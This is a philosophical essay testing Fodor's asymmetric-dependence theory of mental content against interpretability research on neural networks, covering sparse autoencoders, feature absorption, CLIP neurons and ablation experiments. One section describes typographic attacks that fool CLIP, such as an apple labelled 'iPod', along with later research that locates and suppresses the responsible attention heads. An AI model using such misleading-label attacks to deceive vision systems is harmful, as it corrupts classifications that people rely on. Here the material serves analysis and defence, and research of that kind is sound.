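We can learn more about causes from statistics when the conditions vary. For example, someone can find out which switch controls a ceiling light by flipping one switch at a time. Pietsch uses this example in *Nothing New Under the Sun* to introduce what he calls variational induction, a method of inferring what makes a difference by comparing cases that differ in one respect. He argues that language models learn from text in this way and therefore pick up more than accidental regularities.

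In Pietsch's main example, the training text includes sentences that give "Hund" as the German for "dog", "chien" as the French for "dog", and "Katze" as the German for "cat". A model that ignored either the language or the animal would get at least one ending wrong. Another sentence calls "dog" a token instead of a word and still ends in "Hund", so a model that relied on that difference would also make errors. Training reduces such errors, and so pushes the model to rely on the words that determine the ending. He adds that developers delete repeated sentences from training data, which makes sense if a model learns more from variety than from repetition.

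He accepts that the text may not vary enough. If one sentence translates "dog" into German and the only other one translates "cat" into French, we can't tell whether the animal or the language changed the ending. Real training text varies enough to separate many such pairs, which is a good reason to think models learn more than which words tend to appear together.

In Pietsch's comparisons, the causes are earlier tokens and the effect is the next token. His argument would have to extend to features inside the model, and show that differences between words reliably correspond to differences between things, before it could support a claim about F's content. Even then, it would establish only which things make a difference to F. Asymmetric dependence concerns what happens to the link from foxes to F when the link from dogs to F is broken, so the method of difference would need one case with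 the dog link intact and another with it broken. In a network with fixed weights, the dog link is the same for every input, so no text or photograph can supply the second case.

Training also doesn't have to favour one arrangement of links over another. Suppose a token follows a certain passage in a proportion y of cases, and the model gives it probability x. Pietsch shows that the average training loss, −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x), is lowest when x equals y. The model can match these frequencies with different internal connections. If A and B both used F to predict captions, and were otherwise alike, they would have the same loss. Pietsch notes that narrow layers force networks to compress information. This might favour A, which has one detector where B has two, but the preference would come from how the networks are built, not from the statistics they learn from.

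### Agreement between models

Separately trained models often treat the same pairs of things as similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models improve, even when one model learns from images and another from text. If so, this convergence might suggest that the models represent the same things and that these things exist.

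*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects the Platonic hypothesis as unclear and unmotivated. It also reports how Huh and colleagues define a world model, as a set of vectors whose dot products reproduce the pointwise mutual information between events:

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Roche and Sober consider the same quantity as a measure for T7 and T8, and note that it makes both rules equivalent to T6. Complete convergence of this kind would therefore be agreement about co-occurrence, which leaves much undecided, as the two networks show.

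The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the chance score on some measures. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so the highest chance score rises too.

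To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores many times, and took a high value from the shuffled scores as the new zero. If that value is 0.25 and the real score is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.2. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before correction and 0.45 afterwards. For a measure of whether items have the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the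 Platonic hypothesis is that models agree in the strongest sense, but the overlap between neighbours that supports it is one of the weakest kinds of agreement.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's disjunction problem to these claims. An internal state may vary with dogs, with images of dogs and with things people mistake for dogs. Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't determine which of these the state represents. Two models that both place foxes at dusk near dogs may share a mistake or a category that includes both animals, and their representations have matching neighbours in either case.

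Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the problem has practical consequences. They say this work proves that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and "target properties", which makes it harder to tell which activations contribute to content. But Gröger and colleagues compared models with each other, not with properties of the world. Their correction removes chance agreement, and the remaining agreement still needs to be interpreted.

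The correction would not separate networks A and B. For any given photograph, F has the same value in both, so a measure of the similarity between its activity in A and in B would give the maximum score, which the correction leaves unchanged. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of a model does with a state and which components act on which others. The second kind of study would distinguish A from B.

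## What switches a feature on: evidence from varied inputs

Researchers need to know what activates a feature before they can work out how its causes depend on one another. To find out, they give a network many different inputs and record which ones activate a feature F. The recordings can show that dogs and foxes both activate F, but not which of these causal links depends on the other.

These studies were mostly designed to find out whether people can understand the parts of a network, or how to stop people from fooling the network.

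### How a feature gets its label

A researcher usually starts with the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. This can mislead, because weaker activations may have other causes. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match pictures with captions. One of its neurons responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". They sorted more than 400 images by hand, without seeing how much each one activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium ones, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people shown. The main cause of the neuron's activation therefore depends on how strongly it must activate to count as on.

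Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) guarded against this problem in *Towards Monosemanticity* by sampling from each feature's whole range of activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 neurons of a very small language model, which gave them a dictionary of 4,096 units. They then divided each feature's activations into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One member of the team scored 412 intervals from 162 units and neurons, without knowing whether each came from a dictionary unit or a neuron. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant he couldn't even guess what they responded to. The median for dictionary units was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

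They also tested labels on new text. Claude read passages that activated a feature, wrote an explanation, and used only that explanation to predict the feature's activity on 540 tokens it hadn't seen. Its predictions were better for dictionary units than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanations to pick the next tokens a feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for dictionary units and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

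A label that predicts a feature's activity on new text is evidence of a law. But if foxes sometimes activate feature F, the label "dogs and sometimes foxes" can predict F's activity better than "dogs" alone.

Most of these checks also measure specificity, which is how often X is present when F is active. Fodor's first clause concerns sensitivity, which is how often F is active when X is present. One of Bricken and colleagues' units responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the unit. Arabic script accounts for 25% of the tokens at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. The unit is highly specific, but in a random sample it was inactive on all five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-", which activated a different unit.

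*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, but reports difficulty measuring sensitivity rigorously, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. So when a published label says that a feature represents X, there is usually better evidence about which other things activate the feature than about whether Xs reliably activate it.

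### One feature, many forms

One of the roughly 34 million units in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 of the unit's activations from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (text that the label fits cleanly), and the strong activations fitted the label well. As a basic check of sensitivity, the team tried the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. The unit had the highest average activation in the dictionary every time. Photographs of the bridge also activate it, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text.

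This unit can't mean any single word or language, since it would still respond to the others without that one. But this doesn't show how each language activates the unit. If the model had to convert a Greek sentence into something specifically English before the unit activated, the Greek link would depend asymmetrically on the English one, and the unit might mean the English phrase.

Later work makes this less likely. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activates the same core features for smallness and oppositeness, and that larger models share more of their features between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when neither English nor any other language dominated the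 mixture, so sharing doesn't require going through English. A model trained mostly on English might still go through English, however, and recordings of its activity wouldn't settle whether it does.

The Golden Gate unit is also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, and they have different consequences for Fodor's theory:

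- The strength of the activation may express the model's confidence that the bridge is present. A similar bridge would then be like the fox at dusk, and its link would plausibly depend on the Golden Gate link.
- The unit may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The other landmarks would then be associations, as milk is for "cow", and Fodor's defenders have no good account of why those should be dependent.
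- Directions that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with one another. A landmark could then activate the unit by a route of its own, and the unit would fail Fodor's test.

All of these would produce much the same recordings.

Varied inputs are better at ruling contents out. Templeton and colleagues found a unit that is active when a programmer misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt" in Python. It responds to the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. The same typo in an English sentence doesn't activate it, so it doesn't respond to misspellings in general. It also responds to code that divides by zero, so "typos in code" is too narrow. The team interpreted the unit as representing a broad variety of errors in code. Each test ruled out a candidate, but most also revealed another cause of the unit's activity, and Fodor's theory requires an account of how all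 those causes are related.

Another unit is active on the name of a function that adds numbers. It responds to "bar" when the program defines "bar" as addition, but not when it defines "bar" as multiplication. It also responds when "bar" calls another function that adds. Since the name is the same each time, the unit can't mean the word "bar". This case is more favourable for Fodor than a feature for dogs, because a function that adds is itself text. The model receives the function, not just a description of it, so much of the distality problem disappears.

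### Cat faces and car fronts

The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier. It might have been responding to a single shape shared by cats' eyes and headlights. Goh and colleagues describe how researchers tested this with feature visualisation, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts an image to make a neuron more active. This produced a complete cat's head, whiskers included, and also the chrome and corners of a car. The researchers concluded that the neuron has two kinds of cause, making it "genuinely OR(cat, car)".

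The images are strong evidence that both cats and cars activate the neuron, but weaker evidence that the two links are independent. If they were independent, the neuron would mean neither cat nor car. Whiskers may add to the neuron's activation without being enough on their own. If the neuron also needed input from an earlier detector for round, shiny shapes to respond to either cats or cars, disabling that detector would break both links. The neuron still wouldn't mean cat or car, but round, shiny shapes would become a candidate for its content.

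Goh and colleagues found stranger mixtures in CLIP, such as a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little except some letters. They suggest that such neurons may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart. If so, one of the links may have begun as a confusion with another. For Fodor, that history matters only if the links still depend on each other in the finished network.

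Mixing causes can reduce a network's loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. On a function-based theory, its content should be A-or-B, because responding to both reduced the loss. Fodor's clauses give it neither A nor B, so neither theory yields the single content a researcher might hope for.

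Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely in response to mixed neurons, and the candidate features these autoencoders find do differ from individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues sampled units from their smallest dictionary and found that 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. However, Bricken and colleagues warn that some mixing may persist in a unit's weaker activations.

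### Words that start with S

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes units that respond to too few inputs, whereas mixed units respond to too many. Chanin and colleagues studied published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and looked for units that are active on words with a given first letter. One unit seems to detect words that start with S but is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Another unit, active on forms of "short", supplies the missing first-letter information, which they confirmed by switching that unit off. They call this feature absorption.

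The cause is the penalty that keeps most units at zero. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and adds them together when it reads "short". With one unit for each direction, both units need an activation of 1, so the penalised sum is 2. If the "short" unit's direction instead points halfway between the two, that unit can rebuild the total by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training moves toward the one with the smaller penalty, which leaves the S unit at zero on "short".

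Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in an artificial example with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the unit for the more common feature did not activate if the rarer one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries.

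The S unit's failure to activate on "short" is hard to treat as an exception to a law. Fodor's laws allow for exceptions when something disables the mechanism, as when a wall keeps a river from eroding its bank. A defender can therefore say that words starting with S cause the unit to activate unless something blocks them, as the presence of "short" does. But a dog that passes unseen at midnight would have been visible at noon, whereas "short" appears to be an exception wherever it occurs. If that counts as interference, it is hard to see what failure to respond wouldn't. A unit that responded to only half of all S words could obey the same law, with a blocker for each of the others.

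A critic can also avoid the exception by proposing a law about words that start with S and aren't "short". Rule T6, which picks the candidate most likely to activate the unit, would favor this content. Fodor could reply that such an artificial class can't appear in a law, as he would also have to say about L, the list of inputs that activate a feature. That reply seems reasonable when the class excludes one word, but less so when it excludes hundreds.

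The dependence clause doesn't settle this, because it applies only to things that activate the unit, and "short" doesn't activate it. Absorption therefore raises the question of whether there is a law at all. The labelling methods that measure only specificity would miss it.

The gap may be due to the autoencoder, in which case the model may contain a better candidate. Chanin and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read a word's first letter from the model's activations. The probes did better than any autoencoder, and the S probe recognised "short", so the law may hold for its direction even though it fails for the unit. But neurons can have similar gaps without any autoencoder. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP's neuron for the United States generally doesn't respond to the names of American cities, which instead activate more specific neurons, such as one for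 the West Coast. CLIP's neuron for Europe, however, does respond to European cities.

Tests by Chanin and colleagues suggest that changing only an autoencoder's size or sparsity won't eliminate absorption. They hoped to reduce it by training a second autoencoder on the first one's directions, or by building hierarchies into the dictionary.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP has one network for pictures and one for captions, and each turns its input into a vector. To classify a picture, CLIP scores the picture's vector against the vectors of several captions, using the same multiply-and-add as before, and converts the scores into probabilities. The vector for the caption "iPod" therefore defines a direction in the picture network's activation space, and that direction can serve as the feature F.

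OpenAI reported in 2021 that handwritten words in a photograph could often fool CLIP. In an example from The Decoder, CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when the apple has a note with the word "iPod" on it. Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave iPod a probability of 95.5% and meerkat 0.2%. Objects and text can also activate the same neuron. OpenAI found one that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

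The probabilities depend on which captions are on the list. A caption such as "an apple with a note on it" might have scored higher, so the result doesn't imply that CLIP failed to register the apple. It does show that the written word activates F with no iPod present. CLIP also recognises many objects that carry no writing, so F presumably has a link to the look of iPods as well. There are three ways in which the two links could be related:

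- The word link depends on the object link. F may then mean iPod, and CLIP makes a mistake about the apple.
- The object link depends on the word link. This would be so if CLIP recognised iPods only by reading the name on them. F might then mean the word, and CLIP would be right about the note.
- Neither depends on the other, and Fodor's clauses give F neither content.

The original experiments don't distinguish between these, but later researchers looked for separate routes. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) separated information about written words from information about objects well enough to defend against such attacks, in tests on 180 images of 20 objects with 8 misleading words. *Dyslexify* (2025) pasted a false label onto each picture and trained one probe to read the true object and another to read the label. At the final layer, the label probe was right more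 than 99% of the time in every model tested.

Work from 2026 locates the routes more exactly, in attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a picture to another. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that some heads deal overwhelmingly with written words and others with the shapes of objects. Reducing the word heads' attention to text suppressed the effect of the writing and preserved object recognition. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that weakening or removing the heads that process text made CLIP much better at classifying objects with misleading labels.

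These results count against the view that CLIP recognises objects only by reading. They don't show whether the word link depends on the object link. Testing that would require disabling the object heads and checking whether the written word still works, which people who want to stop attacks have no reason to do. Because the heads are separate, the word probably would still work, which would mean that the links are independent. But the 2021 examples came from an older CLIP design that used mainly convolutions instead of attention heads, so the routes may have been less separate there.

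If the links are independent, then on Fodor's clauses F doesn't mean iPod, and its response to the labelled apple isn't a mistake. This is awkward for a theory meant to explain error, since nearly everyone describes the case as one. A function-based theory has difficulty too, because responding to the word would have reduced CLIP's errors just as responding to the object did. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet, where a picture with "iPod" written on it probably often had a caption about iPods. Goh and colleagues think of CLIP's neurons as detectors of topics. If F means the topic of iPods, it fits the labelled apple fairly well, and the mistake lies with whoever uses the score to identify the object.

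The Decoder reported OpenAI's view that this weakness was peculiar to CLIP and came from training on text and images together. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a later benchmark, SCAM, in which misleading labels still reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

### Whether the units belong to the model

Fodor's theory can assign content only to a symbol, but a dictionary unit is, strictly speaking, part of the autoencoder and not of the model. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are only a convenient description.

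The team tested whether their units reflect only patterns in the text. They shuffled the trained model's weights at random and trained another autoencoder on the result. Many of the new autoencoder's units responded to a single token, and the team couldn't make much sense of the rest. Training had therefore added structure that the text alone didn't supply. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found an Arabic-script unit whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original unit. This suggests that such units have some basis in trained models generally, although both sets of units came from the same method and the same kind of data.

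The units also change with the size of the dictionary, which is a greater difficulty. A small dictionary's unit for words that start with L may be split in a larger one into separate units for capital and lower-case L. Chanin and colleagues mention researchers who trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's directions and divided a unit for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If that analysis is right, the Einstein unit is a compound, and Fodor's clauses don't apply to it. Similarly, one dictionary might have a single unit that responds to dogs and foxes, while a larger one has a unit for each. Whether the model ever mistakes a fox for a dog would then depend on how many units a researcher had asked for.

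Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and researchers can likewise choose the division that best suits their purpose. This approach makes sense for controlling a model or predicting its behaviour, but it creates a problem for Fodor's theory. If the choice of symbols depends on a researcher's purposes, so do the symbols' contents, and purposes are among the things he wanted content to explain.

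Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They argue that autoencoders recover directions that the model's own computation relies on, and do so without labels, so nobody imposes the contents from outside. They also argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have placed on representation, including two from Fodor's earlier work, but asymmetric dependence isn't one of the five. Their point about labels is good, but the sparsity penalty is also a human choice, and in the case of "short" it produced a gap that doesn't match any gap in what the model has learned.

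A direction in activation space can respond reliably to dogs without affecting what the model does. This is a problem for one reply Fodor might make, that he never needed a privileged list of parts because a researcher could apply the clauses to every direction and see which ones pass. A unit can also affect what the model does without standing for anything in the input, for example by counting the steps in a calculation, and a list of its strongest activations would not make that clear.

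Interventions give better evidence that a direction matters. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate unit at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The later layers evidently respond to that direction in a way that fits its label. But testing Fodor's clauses would require blocking the routes by which the bridge's name, its photographs and the other landmarks activate the unit.

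## Breaking links inside a trained network

An experimenter can change any connection in a trained network and then show it the same photographs again. Fodor's dependence clause concerns what would happen after such changes, so these experiments bear on it more directly than recordings of the network's activity do. The published experiments that come closest to testing the clause had other aims.

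### The test and its measure

Take a feature F and two kinds of thing that activate it, dogs and foxes. The test has four steps:

1. Choose F and a threshold, and keep both fixed.
2. Show the network photographs that played no part in finding F, and record how often dogs, foxes and other scenes activate it.
3. Change something upstream of F so that dogs stop activating it, then show the foxes again.
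4. Undo that change, break the fox link instead, and show the dogs again.

The strength of a link is the rate at which that kind activates F, minus the rate for scenes with neither animal. If F is on for 5% of all scenes, a rate of 5% for foxes is no link at all. Let s be the strength of the fox link before the dog link breaks, and s′ its strength afterwards. The dependence of the fox link on the dog link is the share of its strength that it loses:

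D = (s − s′) / s.

If the strength falls from 0.30 to 0.06, D is 0.8. For F to mean dog, D has to be near 1 in this direction and near 0 in the other. Fodor wrote of links that either break or survive, but a network will often give values in between. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes "graceful degradation", the tendency of a damaged network to get worse gradually instead of failing all at once. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand how large D must be for a link to count as broken.

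Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, 2025) used a similar share for another purpose. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". They measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' log-probabilities, which averaged about 3.3. To find out how much of this preference depended on what an autoencoder had captured, they removed that part of the activations and divided the resulting drop in preference by the drop from replacing the activations with their average. If averaging lowered the preference from 3.3 to 0.3 and removal lowered it to 0.6, removal would have destroyed 2.7 of the 3.0 that could be lost, or 90%.

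Fodor's clauses concern what activates F, so a test of them has to change something between the photograph and F. Switching off F itself is easier but useless here. Setting F to zero stops dogs, foxes and everything else from activating it, so D is 1 in both directions for any feature in any network. Ablating F can show what F does to later layers, but not what activates it.

### Four results from one network

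In network A, a shared dog-shape detector turns F on for 90 of 100 dogs, 30 of 100 foxes and no other scene. Suppose the network also has a dog unit and a fox unit, both slightly unreliable and neither connected to F. Among the animals that activate F, the dog unit responds to 81 of the 90 dogs and 3 of the 30 foxes, and the fox unit responds to 27 of the 30 foxes and 9 of the 90 dogs. An experimenter could cut the connection from the shared detector to F. She could also suppress F's response to dogs by connecting the dog unit to F with a large negative weight, or suppress its response to foxes by connecting the fox unit in the same way.

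| Change to network A | Dogs that activate F | Foxes that activate F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 30 |
| Cut the shared detector's connection | 0 | 0 |
| Add the suppressor for dogs | 9 | 27 |
| Add the suppressor for foxes | 81 | 3 |

If a link counts as broken once it has lost 90% of its strength, the cut breaks both links. The experimenter therefore has two ways to break each link, which gives four versions of the test.

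| How the dog link breaks | How the fox link breaks | Fox link's loss when the dog link breaks | Dog link's loss when the fox link breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Suppressor for foxes | 100% | 10% | The fox link depends on the dog link |
| Suppressor for dogs | Cut | 10% | 100% | The dog link depends on the fox link |
| Cut | Cut | 100% | 100% | Each depends on the other |
| Suppressor for dogs | Suppressor for foxes | 10% | 10% | Neither depends on the other |

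The network, the photographs and F are the same in every row, and only the experimenter's choice of breaks differs. Yet F may mean dog in the first row, may mean fox in the second, and has neither content in the others.

The first row matches Fodor's treatment of the fox at dusk. A torch stops only foxes, as the suppressor for foxes does, and altering the observer stops both animals, as the cut does. This pairing uses a different method for each animal, and swapping the methods makes fox the content. Using one method for both animals gives a symmetrical result, unless the shared connection is weakened gradually, in which case the animal that drives the detector less strongly stops activating it first. But that method favours the strongest cause of F, which may be a cartoon rather than a real animal.

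Network B is easier to classify because it has separate detectors for dogs and foxes. F still responds to all 30 foxes when the dog detector's connection is cut, and to all 90 dogs when the fox detector's connection is cut. Suppressors give much the same result, so the links are independent with either method. The test can therefore distinguish the two networks, which no statistics about photographs and F could do, but it doesn't give a single answer for network A.

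### Which break belongs to the nearest world

Fodor would say that only one pairing describes the nearest possible worlds. Putnam, in the Gifford Archives lecture, raises the same difficulty with pictures of cats. Fodor must deny that cats would stop causing the word "cat" if pictures of cats stopped causing it. But perhaps the nearest world in which the pictures don't cause the word is one where most people don't know what cats look like. Cats wouldn't cause the word there either, so each link would depend on the other. Fodor could reply that the nearest world is one where people are blind or can't recognise things in pictures, but Putnam finds that implausible. Not knowing what cats look like resembles cutting the shared detector in a network, while being unable to recognise things in pictures resembles adding a suppressor for one kind of cause.

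Putnam suggests that Fodor could take the law to be only that cats *sometimes* cause "cat". If most people forgot what cats look like, some biologists would still know, so the cat link would survive and the dependence could still be asymmetric. This reading doesn't help in network A. One suppressor still lets 9 dogs through and the other 3 foxes, so neither breaks a link in this strict sense. Only the cut breaks one, and then each link depends on the other.

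A researcher might try to replace judgments about nearness with a rule that picks the smallest change in the weights. Each change would have to be measured as a proportion of the original weight, because rescaling a unit can make a suppressor's weight arbitrarily small. Cutting a connection is then a change of 100%, while adding one is an infinitely large change because its original weight is zero. This rule excludes suppressors, but it also favours weakening a connection over cutting it whenever weakening is enough, so the result again depends on which animal activates the detector more strongly.

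A second rule is to choose the break with the fewest side effects. If changes in F's other responses count as side effects, the rule selects the two suppressors, which make the links independent. If only effects elsewhere in the network count, the three changes tie, since each alters only the input to F. Removing the detector would be worse than cutting its connection, because other parts of the network may use it. This version of the rule therefore helps decide where to cut, but not whether to cut or suppress.

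The researcher could also try many breaks and accept a result only if they all produce it. That would guard against the quirks of a single edit, but how often the results agree depends on how she generates the breaks. Deleting connections at random will mostly produce cuts, while a search for edits that stop dogs from activating the feature and change little else will find suppressors. Requiring the same result from every possible break is too strict, at least if new connections and units are allowed, because no link could then depend asymmetrically on another. If anything upstream distinguishes dogs from foxes, someone can build a suppressor that stops only dogs, and the fox link counts as independent. Otherwise, no edit can stop one animal without stopping the other, and the links depend on each other.

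### Tools for making a break

The simplest way to interfere with a component is ablation, which replaces its activation with a fixed value. Mueller explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that zero is generally a poor choice, except for units that are normally at zero, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers often use the component's average activation instead, but the average can also be abnormal. If the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the circle's centre, a state that no input produces.

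An abnormal state can make the fox link look dependent when it isn't. Foxes might stop activating F because the ablation disturbed the whole layer, not because their route to F runs through the detector. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* requires ruling out mere disturbance as the explanation for an intervention's effect. One precaution would be to make an equally large change in another direction and check that foxes still activate F.

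Activation patching takes the replacement value from a different input. In Mueller's example, a researcher runs a language model on "The managers", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The manager". If the model then becomes more likely to continue with "are" instead of "is", the component helps determine the form of the verb. For network A, the researcher could save the shared detector's activation on an empty field. Inserting that value for every photograph is equivalent to the cut. Inserting it only for photographs of dogs is equivalent to a perfect suppressor for dogs, except that the researcher's labels replace the dog unit. Because the second procedure never changes the activation for photographs of foxes, the network's unchanged response to them is not evidence that the fox link is independent.

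Concept erasure removes whatever separates two labelled groups in a layer's activations. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart, remove the direction it uses from the activations, and repeat. The result depends on which groups they compare, even when a researcher could describe each comparison as erasing the concept "dog". If the labels separate dogs from empty fields, erasure removes the dog-like shape, and dogs and foxes both stop activating F. If the labels separate dogs from foxes, erasure removes only what distinguishes the two animals, and both may still activate F.

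A related method changes information instead of erasing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered the information that BERT, a Google language model, encoded about the boundaries of relative clauses, and aimed to leave everything else intact. The change affected whether BERT predicted a singular or a plural verb, as expected from English grammar. This method resembles replacing a network's representation of a dog with that of a non-dog, so the choice of replacement matters as much as it does in patching.

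Circuit tracing helps a researcher decide where to intervene. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work from 2025 on attribution graphs, which map the intermediate steps from an input to an output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found features for rhyming words that became active before the model wrote the line leading to them. For Fodor's test, a researcher could trace the routes from a dog photograph and a fox photograph to F to see where they meet. Breaking a link before that point could change F's response to only one of the animals, while breaking a link after it would change the response to both.

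### Hidden routes and chains of causes

Mueller argues that experiments of this kind miss causes in predictable ways. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one rock at a time therefore suggests that neither mattered, because the bottle still breaks. This is called overdetermination, and it can hide a route to F.

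Mueller notes that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, so removing one has at least some effect. But a threshold can hide that effect. Suppose dogs activate F through two routes that contribute 6 each, and F counts as on above 5. Cutting either route lowers the activation from 12 to 6, but F stays on, so the rate at which dogs activate it does not fall. Measuring average activation as well as the rate would reveal both routes.

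There is better evidence for preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. In the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John, some attention heads normally copy the right name and others serve as backups. Mueller cites the backup heads as a case of preemption because they take over when the main heads are removed. Makelov and colleagues intervened on groups of heads to get a stronger effect than single heads would give.

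Backups are a problem for Fodor's theory as well as for experimenters. Suppose every fox that activates F does so through the dogs' route, but a separate backup for foxes starts working when that route is cut. Foxes then still activate F, so their link counts as independent and F doesn't mean dog, even though the backup never contributed to any activation of F in the intact network. A defender of Fodor could require experimenters to disable backups first, but would need a reason to treat the backup as an obstacle to the test rather than as part of the fox link.

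Finding every hidden route takes a lot of computation, because even 20 components can be removed in 1,048,575 different combinations. Mueller suggests building up the set step by step, adding the most promising component each time, and using more varied inputs. He also recommends activating components that are off, in addition to removing ones that are on. For Fodor's test, activating the dog unit or the fox unit directly would help to locate routes, but it would count as steering, not as a cause that acts through the input.

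The other problem is that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In a network, foxes may activate an ear unit that raises F and a snout unit that lowers F by the same amount. F then depends on the ear unit, and the ear unit depends on foxes, but foxes have no effect on F. A researcher who traces a route through a circuit must therefore also check that the start of the route affects the end.

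Dependence between links may not be transitive. If toys activate feature F only because foxes do, and foxes only because dogs do, it doesn't follow that breaking the dog link would break the toy link, because the kind of break that stops dogs from activating F may differ from the kind that stops foxes. Fodor's clause requires every other link to depend on the dog link, so an experimenter has to test directly whether breaking the dog link also breaks the toy link.

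Mueller's own case study involves a feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had traced the circuit the model uses to predict "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Part of that circuit was a succession feature, which promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing seemed to activate this feature, because the method left out components that affected it but not the final prediction.

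Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the target. He found a chain of earlier features that responded first to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers in any order, and then to increasing sequences. Features in another chain responded first to all commas, then only to commas in lists of numbers, and then to both the commas and the numbers in such lists. He concluded that the feature responds to succession, but mainly of numbers.

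Fodor's clauses are about what activates F, so testing them requires the same change of target. Mueller's results suggest breaking the route from increasing sequences to the feature, checking whether comma-separated lists of numbers still activate it, and then trying the reverse. He also found features for citations that contain numbers, and suggests giving priority to causes that explain more of the behaviour. That is reasonable for making a readable diagram, but Fodor's clause has no exception for minor causes. If citations activate the feature independently, the feature fails the test even if such citations are rare.

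### A test built on Fodor's theory of concepts

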